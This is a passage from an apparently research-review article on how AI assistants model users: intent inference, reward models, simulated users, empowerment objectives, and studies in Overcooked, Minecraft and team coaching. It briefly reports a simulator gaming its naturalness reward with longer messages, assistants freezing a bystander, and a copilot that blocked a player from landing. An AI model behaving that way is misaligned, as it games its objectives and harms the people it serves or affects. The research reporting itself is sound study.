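Here λ sets the size of the bonus. In the "fix this" example, corrected code led by 0.36. Suppose a matching answer gets a bonus of 3 and the other gets none. If the system infers that the user wants an explanation, corrected code falls behind by 2.64 and its probability drops to 0.07. If it infers that the user wants corrected code, the lead grows to 3.36 and the probability rises to 0.97.

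On a test of cultural and community preferences, A-IPO had a win rate of 68.1% with GPT-2 Large, compared with 58.6% for DPO. When the researchers replaced the inferred intent with one fixed average intent, the win rate fell to 58.4%, which suggests that inferring intent accounts for the gain. With Pythia-2.8B, A-IPO reached 41.6% and DPO 31.9%. Both language models are small and old, and the researchers built two of their three benchmarks, including this one.

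A wrong guess about the intent makes the result worse, because the bonus then goes to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues warn that such errors could reinforce stereotypes. One of their example questions is which drink probably caused the liver disease of a man called Ali Khalid, and the system is meant to consider his cultural background. But a name is weak evidence about what someone drinks. If two users both type only "fix this", the prompt doesn't show which one wants code and which one wants an explanation.

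### Why a preferred answer is not the user's purpose

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise their lease because they want to know whether they can keep a dog. The chatbot writes two summaries, and neither mentions pets. An annotator prefers the clearer one, and the user might well agree. The reward model then learns correctly that the clearer summary is better, but the user still doesn't know whether they can keep a dog.

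The comparison reveals only which of the two summaries the annotator preferred. People with many different purposes, such as a tenant worried about the deposit or a student practising legal English, would have made the same choice. An intent model would instead represent the purpose behind the choice, such as "find out whether the lease allows a dog". It could then favour a summary containing the clause on pets, even if nobody had compared such a summary with another.

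People can also prefer an answer that works against their purpose. A student studying for a maths exam may prefer a full solution to a hint, although they would learn more from the hint. If the system treats that choice as the student's purpose, it will give them full solutions instead of hints.

A reward model may not learn why people chose as they did, even when their reasons were good. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a judge who weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and trained reward models on the judge's choices alone. When the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the model correctly predicted 67.8% of choices between new answers with the same correlation. It predicted only 59.7% when the correlation in the new answers was negative,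 so that more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well. Training on data where the ratings were uncorrelated raised that figure to 64.5%.

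## User models without a reward function

The user models described so far explain behaviour as an attempt to reach a goal or maximise a reward. Reward-free models do not include a reward function for the user. Some researchers leave it out because they only want to predict what people do. Others doubt that people's judgments fit on one scale, that an assistant needs to know what its user wants, or that preferences are the right thing to model.

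### Copying what people do

Behaviour cloning trains a model on records of past actions. If people whose gripper was 10 steps from the mug pushed left nine times out of ten, the model predicts a left push with probability 0.9. It has no variable for the user's goal, and it learns the choice rule from the records instead of deriving it from values. If most users steer too wide around a vase, the model predicts that they will. A noisily rational model would have to treat each wide turn as a separate mistake, or as a wish to stay far from vases.

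The model's main weakness is that small errors compound when it has to produce a sequence of actions. Suppose the records only show people moving the gripper straight to the mug, and the model makes a wrong move at 1% of steps. A wrong move puts the gripper in a position that appears in no record, so the model's next predictions are little more than guesses, and the gripper may never get back on course. If it never does, it spends on average about half a step off course during a 10-step task and about 37 steps during a 100-step task, which is about 70 times as many for a task 10 times as long.

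Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, with Gordon, they published a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, a person says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. An assistant that only predicts the user's next push is less affected, because each prediction starts from the gripper's real position.

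### Language models that play the user

Developers often train and test chatbots on simulated users because conversations with real people are slow and expensive. The simulator is usually a language model that receives a description of a task, such as returning a pair of shoes, and writes the customer's messages. The description gives the simulator a goal, but the simulator doesn't assign values to the possible messages. It learns the probability of each one directly from how people write.

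According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the dominant way to build such a simulator for training is to prompt a language model to role-play as a user. The prompt may also include a persona, such as someone impatient who expects short answers. The alternative is to train a model on the user's side of recorded conversations, as Naous, Laban and colleagues did with UserLM-8b in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). They argue that models trained to be good assistants make unrealistic users because their messages are too cooperative and well organised.

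#### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, which involved flights and online orders. The participants read each task and played the customer, and the same AI agent served both the people and the simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, its messages differed from people's in several ways:

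| Share of messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each measure of this kind, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure, so GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 out of 100. They averaged these scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7.

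Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. The simulators tended to volunteer details that the agent would otherwise have had to ask for, and complained less when something went wrong. With the four models specially trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, the agent did worse than with real users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

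In a small test on 50 tasks, giving the GPT-5-mini simulator a persona based on these differences made it behave more like people in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A simulator can also get the average success rate nearly right and still be wrong about individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from no successes in five simulated attempts to five. The average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. But with these participants, the tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time, and those with a simulated rate of 60% succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because a task that sometimes succeeds can still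 fail five times in a row.

The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with success rates off by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent completed fewer tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English too (39.4%, compared with 50.6%), a problem that testing with simulated users alone would have missed.

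#### Staying on task and sounding human

Prompted chatbots usually stick to the task but don't sound like people, while models trained on real users' messages usually sound like people but stray from the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to combine the strengths of both in a simulator called UserLM-2.0. They took a model trained on real users' messages and improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for conveying every part of the task and for conversations that a second network, the discriminator, classified as real. These rewards are part of the training procedure and don't represent what a user values. The researchers had to retrain the discriminator every 25 steps because, against a fixed one, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in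 fewer turns.

A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out the instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, a large improvement on 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most natural of the prompted chatbots, passed a detector in only 10.2% of its conversations. However, passing one detector out of three is a lenient standard, and more than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations were still invalid.

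### Preferences without scores

The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent a judge whose choices go round in a circle. Suppose someone compares three summaries of a lease:

| Summary | Words | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 1 |

They pick the more accurate summary if it has at least two fewer errors, and otherwise the shorter one. They therefore prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

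Now suppose each of these choices comes out this way two thirds of the time. To reproduce odds of two to one, the scores would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln 2, r(B) − r(C) = ln 2 and r(C) − r(A) = ln 2

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to about 2.08, so no scores satisfy all the equations. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, with a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model with a separate probability for each pair gets 0.64.

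A group can produce the same figures even if each member is consistent. If a third of the judges rank the summaries A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A again beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues proposed a way to train language models without scores. Their preference model takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that people prefer the first, without assuming that each answer has a value of its own. Because there may be no best answer, they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For the three summaries, the equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time. A system that always gave A would lose to C two times out of three, while the even mixture wins half the time against any of them.

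If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium is always to give that answer. In the earlier example with two groups of programmers, bare code won 60% of its comparisons with each rival, but the pooled scores favoured code with comments. A pairwise model would choose bare code whether or not the explanation was available, so the 40% of users who like bare code least would always get it.

Some later methods reintroduce a numerical reward for training. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Swamy and colleagues have the system produce several attempts and reward each one by the share of the others it beats. This reward depends on what else the system currently produces, so it isn't a fixed value that the user places on the attempt.

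#### How often judgments really cycle

The evidence on whether individuals make circular choices is mixed. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that most of eight people did so when choosing between gambles, but he had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested they might. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober concluded that the choices in such experiments mostly fit people whose rankings vary from moment to moment but are consistent at each moment. Such people can still violate the Bradley–Terry formula, for the same reason the group of consistent judges did.

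A single cycle proves little, because noise can produce one. Someone who chooses at random between each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and someone who follows Bradley–Terry with scores of 2, 1 and 0 does so about 13% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, whatever the scores. If one direction keeps turning up more often than the other, no set of scores can account for the difference.

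Much of the data used to train chatbots can't reveal preference cycles. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and developers commonly collect only two. Some developers ask annotators to rank several answers instead, but a ranking can't contain a cycle.

### Empowerment

Suppose a box blocks the way to the glass, so the user can only reach the mug. Moving the box helps a user who wants the glass and does no harm to one who wants the mug, so the assistant doesn't need to know which the user wants.

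A person's empowerment is their influence over what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. When the user can reach only the mug, their empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Moving the box puts a second object within reach and raises their empowerment to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With four objects within reach, it would be 2 bits.

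The general definition also covers uncertain results:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's sequence of actions, S is the state they end up in, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the outcome from the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the arm picked an object at random regardless of the joystick, the user would sometimes get each object, but their empowerment would be 0. If it went to the wrong object 12% of the time, their empowerment would be about 0.47 bits.

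An assistant that uses empowerment only needs to know what the user can do and how the world responds, so it does not have to infer the user's goal.

#### Empowerment against goal inference

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. In one set of trials, the person started at the centre with a block on each side:

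| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. An assistant trying to increase the person's empowerment would have moved it. But with a short and correct list of goals, goal inference got the person to the goal in about half as many steps as the empowerment method.

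Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's inputs. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Adding this measure to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001), mainly because the copilot learned to steady the craft. When the researchers gave the measure too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. The baseline copilot had no explicit list of goals, so the study doesn't show that empowerment beats goal inference with real people.

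*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with what the user actually does. If the user is equally likely to go for the mug or the glass, their effective empowerment at that choice is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.53 bits if they go for the mug 88% of the time, and to 0 if they always do, even when the glass is in reach. The assistant learns to estimate this quantity from experience and adds it up over time.

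On harder versions of the grid, with up to ten blocks, this method earned much more reward than the one from *AvE*. Goal inference also failed on all but the easiest version. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to compare their method with inferring the partner's reward function:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
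| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Reward inference was a weak baseline here, since it did little or no better than an assistant that acted at random. Also, no real people took part; the partner was a behaviour-cloned model of a person.

#### How reward returns in the proof

Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment and reward are connected:

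√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is the effective empowerment, e is about 2.718 and J is the user's average return. A high empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average return. The proof assumes that the user is noisily rational with coefficient β, that they can eventually reach every state, and that later outcomes count almost as much as early ones. J is an average over many possible reward functions, which the proof assumes are spread evenly over the states the user might want to reach. The assistant doesn't have to infer a reward function, but the argument that its help is useful relies on one.

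An assistant that wrongly assumes rewards are evenly spread can choose the wrong action. Suppose the mug is in reach, the glass is behind the box, and three pens are in a closed drawer. The robot has time either to move the box or to open the drawer. Moving the box would leave the user with two objects in reach (1 bit) and opening the drawer would leave them with four (2 bits), so empowerment favours the drawer. If the user is equally likely to want any of the five objects, the drawer is the right choice, because opening it gives an 80% chance that the object they want is in reach, compared with 40% for moving the box. But if there is a 90% chance that they want the glass and a 2.5% chance for each of the other objects, moving the box is better, with a 92.5% chance compared with 10% for opening the drawer.

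*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) relies on the same assumption when it uses empowerment to measure an AI agent's capability. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, on the grounds that actual goals change and an observer can't identify them. The assistant then doesn't have to infer a goal, but the designer still has to decide which possible goals count.

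People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant that maximised the family's options would work against that decision.

#### Empowerment for a coding assistant

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. When the next few lines are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write those lines and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

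To find where the help should stop, a language model estimates how probable each possible continuation is. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for the next three words, the first two qualify (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) but the third doesn't (0.41). The method therefore relies on imitation too, because the stopping point depends on a model that predicts text.

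Eighteen programmers tried both this empowering assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering one (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and these were about half as long. People may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less. The study didn't compare it with an assistant that infers what the programmer wants or asks them. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward function.

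Users sometimes favour help that leaves them less in control. In a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore have the opposite effect to training it on empowerment.

#### Bystanders who lose influence

When the robot moves the box away from the glass, it may put it in front of somebody else's cup. The user gains 1 bit of empowerment, and the other person may lose as much. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if their actions had less influence than they would have had alongside an assistant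 that moved at random. This table shows how often that happened:

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection therefore applies at least as much to goal inference, which had the higher rate in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

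A preliminary test used a joint objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight on each. Of the 106 layouts where the original empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

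### Norms and reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should stop treating preferences as the basic facts about a person. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, their social roles and the norms they accept, sometimes only when they face a choice. People hold many different values, and there may be no common scale for weighing one against another.

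Suppose an assistant handles messages for a doctor who enjoys a good story and cares about patients' privacy. The doctor sees confidentiality as a professional duty that rules out revealing a patient's secret, however entertaining the story is. A reward function would put a number on both entertainment and privacy, so a sufficiently entertaining story would justify revealing the secret. If it were fitted to the doctor's past messages, it might still predict the doctor's silence, but it wouldn't contain the reason for it. If the patient later gave permission to share the story, an assistant that had modeled the reason could infer at once that the situation had changed.

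Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on these norms. A user model then no longer has to capture preferences, and what users say and do serves as evidence of their values and reasons. A good tutor might still give a hint to the student in the earlier example who prefers a full solution.

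One reply is that the system must still choose between actions. If a tutor consistently gives hints, an observer can describe it as maximising a score that ranks hints above solutions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of some such score. On this view, the norms are just another way of writing a reward function.

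But one of those conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a user can't decide between a career in medicine and one in music. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in medicine would lead them to choose it. For many people it wouldn't, so they neither prefer one career nor are indifferent between the two, and no pair of scores can represent that. The user will eventually choose one, but their choice doesn't show that they preferred it all along.

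An assistant can also choose without a complete ranking. It can rule out the actions that violate a norm and then pick any of the rest, or ask the user. This stops working when norms conflict and every available action violates at least one. If a message reveals that a patient is planning to hurt someone, the doctor's assistant can't respect both confidentiality and the safety of others. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues want the people affected to agree on how to handle such cases, but they don't offer a formula for cases nobody has foreseen. A reward function always ranks the actions, but the ranking depends on the weight the designer gave each value.

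## Which models predict what people do

A system that has watched a user fetch the mug can predict their next trip in two ways. It can assume the user has a goal and predict that they will do whatever gets them the mug, or it can look for a pattern and predict that they will do what they, or people like them, have done before. After hundreds of trips, the two predictions may be almost the same. They differ when the system has seen only a trip or two, or when the user habitually takes a detour.

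### The argument from scarce data

Dragan's 2019 talk *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* gives the main argument for assuming that people act with a purpose. People follow only a small fraction of the policies they could follow. A system that treats people as black boxes has to find that fraction from data alone. Assuming that people have intentions rules out most policies in advance, so the system has less to learn. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias.

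The arm's gripper can be in 19 positions between the mug and the glass. A table of past behaviour needs pushes from each position before it can predict what the user does there. An intent model with β = 1 only has to learn the goal. After two left pushes from anywhere on the line, it predicts another left push with probability 0.87 in all 19 positions. A neural network would share some information between positions, so it would need fewer examples than the table, but it would still have to learn from examples what the intent model assumes.

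Dragan's slides only sketch how a robot's performance might grow with data. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, measured it in a driving simulator where a robot car had to merge in front of another car, also driven by a program. The structured model of this other driver assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as progress along the road and distance from other cars, and learned only the weights. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan.

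Both models started with data from a driver alone on the road. With the structured model, the robot could already merge in front of the driver, because a driver who wants to avoid collisions will slow down for a merging car. With the black-box model, the robot let the driver pass and merged behind. Adding recordings of the driver near a robot car moving at constant speed improved the structured model, but with the black-box model the robot still did not learn to merge in front.

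Letting the robot collect its own data did not help the black-box model either. The robot began by waiting for the driver to pass, so it got no data on how the driver would react to a car cutting in, and it kept waiting. The black-box model matched the structured model only when the researchers trained it on data from a robot that could already merge, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

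The comparison favoured the structured model, because the simulated driver did exactly what that model assumed. Choudhury and colleagues therefore changed the driver. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. The researchers make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that black-box approaches "eventually dominate", and they still expect this in most other settings.

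The structured model succeeded partly because of a lucky mistake. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, so the robot merged in front. Merging was the wrong choice over the few steps the robot planned ahead, but it earned more reward over the whole drive. A more accurate prediction would have led to a worse result. With a different road or planner, the same kind of mistake could just as easily reduce the reward, so a designer can't assume that the better predictor will make the better robot.

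A system can also check whether its assumptions are wrong. Dragan suggests treating β as unknown and updating it along with the goal. Suppose the system knows that the user wants the mug, and it considers β = 0.25 and β = 3 equally likely. The user then pushes right, perhaps to avoid an obstacle that the system can't detect. That push has a probability of 0.38 if β = 0.25 and 0.002 if β = 3, so the probability that β = 0.25 rises to 0.99. The system becomes much less confident about the next push, and a robot moving near this person can leave them more room. A low β here means that the model fits the person's behavior poorly, whether or not the person is careless.

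### Consistent mistakes in a shared kitchen

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested AI players with real people in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soup. AI players trained by self-play, meaning that each practised with copies of itself, worked well together but did badly with people, who didn't make the moves an ideal partner would have made. AI players that had practised with a behaviour-cloned model of people did better with real people.

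This left open whether the problem came from assuming that people have a goal or from assuming that they pursue it well. The noisily rational rule allows for mistakes but treats each one as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the path to the right of a vase is 2 steps shorter than the path to the left, and a user who wants the mug has gone left four mornings in a row. With β = 1, the rule gives the left path a probability of 0.12 on the fifth morning, the same as on the first.

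Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy)

A policy specifies how to act in every situation, so someone who follows one tends to act the same way each time a situation comes up. In a simplified version, the user has a habit of going either left (prior 0.12) or right (prior 0.88) and follows it nine times out of ten. After one trip to the left, the left habit has a probability of 0.55, and after two trips 0.92. On the fifth morning, the model predicts the left path with a probability of 0.90. It has learned this user's detour while still assuming that the user wants the mug and that good policies are more likely than bad ones.

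A real game has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. They then generated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict each action from the ones before it. This method requires the reward function but no data from people.

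They tested the method on recorded games between pairs of real people in three kitchens. Players had six possible actions at each moment, so random guessing has a cross-entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model and a self-play model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution used data only from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes, but it did nearly as well as a cloned model trained on a separate set of human games.

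The results from the three kitchens therefore support both sides of the dispute. A model that assumed people had a purpose worked without any human training data, as Dragan had argued, but only once it allowed for people repeating their mistakes.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI players with each model as a practice partner, then paired them with a simulated person cloned from other human games. Players trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the noisily rational model, and came close to those trained with a cloned model. Remembering their partner's earlier actions made little difference to the AI players, which is surprising if the advantage came from adapting to a partner's habits. The researchers suspect that players with a memory were simply harder to train. Practising with a wide range of plausible partners may also have been enough.

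### Eight models of people building houses

The most detailed comparison since then is the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They then scored eight models on how well each predicted people's actions.

Two of the models maximised reward and used no human records. The first approximated the noisily rational rule through reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, and the second used AlphaZero. Three more used behaviour cloning and differed only in whether they learned from the sessions with a helper, those without, or both. The last three combined each cloned model with planning. The table gives the best result of each kind for people building alone, and converts each cross-entropy into a typical probability for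 the action the person took, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Typical probability | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal | 12.23 | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 1 in 940 | 100% |
| Cloning | 1.89 | 15% | 41% |
| Cloning with planning | 1.98 | 14% | 75% |
| People | – | – | 80% |

These typical probabilities are geometric averages, so a few very bad predictions can pull them down far. A model could also reach 12.23 by giving half the actions a probability of 0.9 and the other half about one in 40 billion.

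The noisily optimal model had a cross-entropy of 12.23, which is worse than guessing evenly among all actions. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. A model that spread its predictions evenly over 20,000 actions would score ln 20,000, or about 9.9. To score 12.23, a model has to concentrate its predictions on the wrong actions. The noisily rational rule spreads its predictions evenly at β = 0, so some lower β would have scored better, and 12.23 isn't the best the rule can do.

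Part of the problem was that the reward-based models built much faster than people. After five minutes they had finished 96% or 97% of the house, compared with 42% for people. Because the models wasted almost no time, they poorly predicted people who did things like walk around to look at the roof. They may also have laid the blocks in a different order.

#### The cloned models knew the goal too

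All eight models in the table received the blueprint as part of their input, so the results are not evidence against predicting from people's goals. The cloned models also predicted from the goal, because they had learned how people with a given blueprint behave. They did better because they learned the choice rule from people instead of assuming that people choose nearly the best action. Knowing the destination also helped predict people's comparisons in the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, where regret fitted their choices better than the sum of rewards did.

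The cloned models also predicted better when given what the builder had done so far. Without a memory of the session, the best one's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and without the builder's previous action as an input it rose to 2.40. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one model cover players of different skill, since it can infer the type of player from the first few minutes. The policy distribution from Overcooked also relies on each player behaving consistently. It was not among the eight models tested, so the Minecraft results are evidence against models that assume near-optimal building, but they don't show how well a purpose-based model that allows for consistent mistakes would have done.

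#### Why the best predictor was not the best practice partner

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a user model mainly to simulate the user while training their assistant, in sessions of up to 1,500 steps. Simulating a session differs from predicting the next action because the model has to continue from whatever situation its own earlier actions have produced.

The small errors of a cloned model add up over such a session. After 10 minutes, the best cloned model had finished 41% of the house, about half as much as people had. An assistant trained with such a model adapts to a partner that keeps getting stuck.

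Adding planning corrects some of these errors. The method, called piKL, searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the cloned model predicts. In its simplest form, this gives

P(action) ∝ cloned probability × exp(value / λ)

where λ sets how strongly the cloned model holds the planner back. Suppose the cloned model gives a probability of 0.6 to wandering off and 0.4 to placing a correct block, which is worth 1 more. With λ = 1, the block's weight becomes 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, and its probability rises to 0.64. The formula is the noisily rational rule with people's habits as a starting point. The Minecraft version approximates this kind of trade-off by simulating sequences of actions.

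The researchers tried three strengths for the cloned model's influence:

| Influence of the cloned model | Cross-entropy | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 65% |
| Cloning without planning | 1.89 | 41% |

As the influence grows, the model predicts single actions better and builds more slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value of 30, which reduced accuracy only slightly (14% instead of 15% in the terms used above) and brought the building speed close to the human figure of 80%.

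They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with cloning and planning did best overall, measured by how much of the house the pair finished and how many actions the simulated user needed. Those trained with the reward-based models did worst. However, the users in this test were the models themselves. Real people tried only an assistant trained with cloning and planning, so there is no direct evidence that they would have liked one trained with pure cloning less.

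The planner considers only some of the possible actions and gives the others a probability of zero. If a person took one of those others even once, the model's cross-entropy would be infinite, however good its other predictions were. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore scored a smoothed version of its predictions, which gives every action at least a small probability.

#### The assistant with real people

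Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they had. The helpfulness ratings mentioned earlier (3.1 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the expert) come from this study. With the new assistant, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05).

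Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it removed the rest. In simulated sessions, the new assistant built 26% of the house, compared with 2.9% for the imitation-trained one.

Only some of this difference can be due to the user model. The imitation-trained assistant had just nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. The training algorithm also mattered, so a good user model was not enough to make a good assistant. With the same cloned model as a practice partner, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced assistants that built at most 7% of the house, while the new algorithm produced one that built 27%.

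### A separate habit for each intention

A model can also combine goals and learned behaviour on a smaller scale. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach for teams of two that learns how people act on each of several possible intentions. In one task, a person and a robot had to work together to carry each of three heavy boxes to a truck. In the other, a police car and a fire truck had to rescue seven flood victims from three sites. The teammates could not talk and often could not see each other, so they could easily head for different places.

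To collect training data, the researchers asked 40 people to play both tasks and click on their current destination, such as a particular box. The participants then watched a replay and corrected any wrong labels. The system used 160 games per task, but only 30% of the labels, to learn how probable every action was under each intention.

Seo and colleagues checked the learned behaviour by giving the model an intention, running it 1,000 times and counting how often it completed that part of the task within 20 steps. The average was 79% for the boxes and 58% for the flood. These figures measure how well the model acts on an intention it is given, which is easier than working out a person's intention from their actions.

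The averages combine very different success rates. The model took a box to the truck in 99.6% of runs, but reached the campsite and rescued its victims in only 38.2%. In the flood task, most failures were runs in which the model achieved no goal in time (38.5% of runs), and it rarely carried out the wrong intention (3.7%). It had apparently learned people's goals better than how to achieve them. Similarly, the cloned Minecraft builders fell behind even though they had the blueprint.

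During a game, the coach uses Bayes' rule to infer each teammate's intention from their movements. It then compares the result it expects from these intentions with the result it would expect if both teammates followed the best shared plan. In the box task, it interrupts if the shared plan is better by more than 6 time steps, with 1 step to account for the interruption and 5 as a safety margin. It then recommends that plan, which the person can ignore.

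In a randomised trial with 30 people per group, the coached teams scored 90.8 in the box task, where each point is one time step saved, compared with 78.6 for teams without a coach (p < 0.001). In the flood task they rescued 6.1 victims on average, compared with 5.3 (p < 0.01). An imperfect model of people's intentions can evidently be part of a useful system. But the control group received no advice, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the user model. A coach that announced a good plan now and then, without inferring anybody's intentions, might also have helped.

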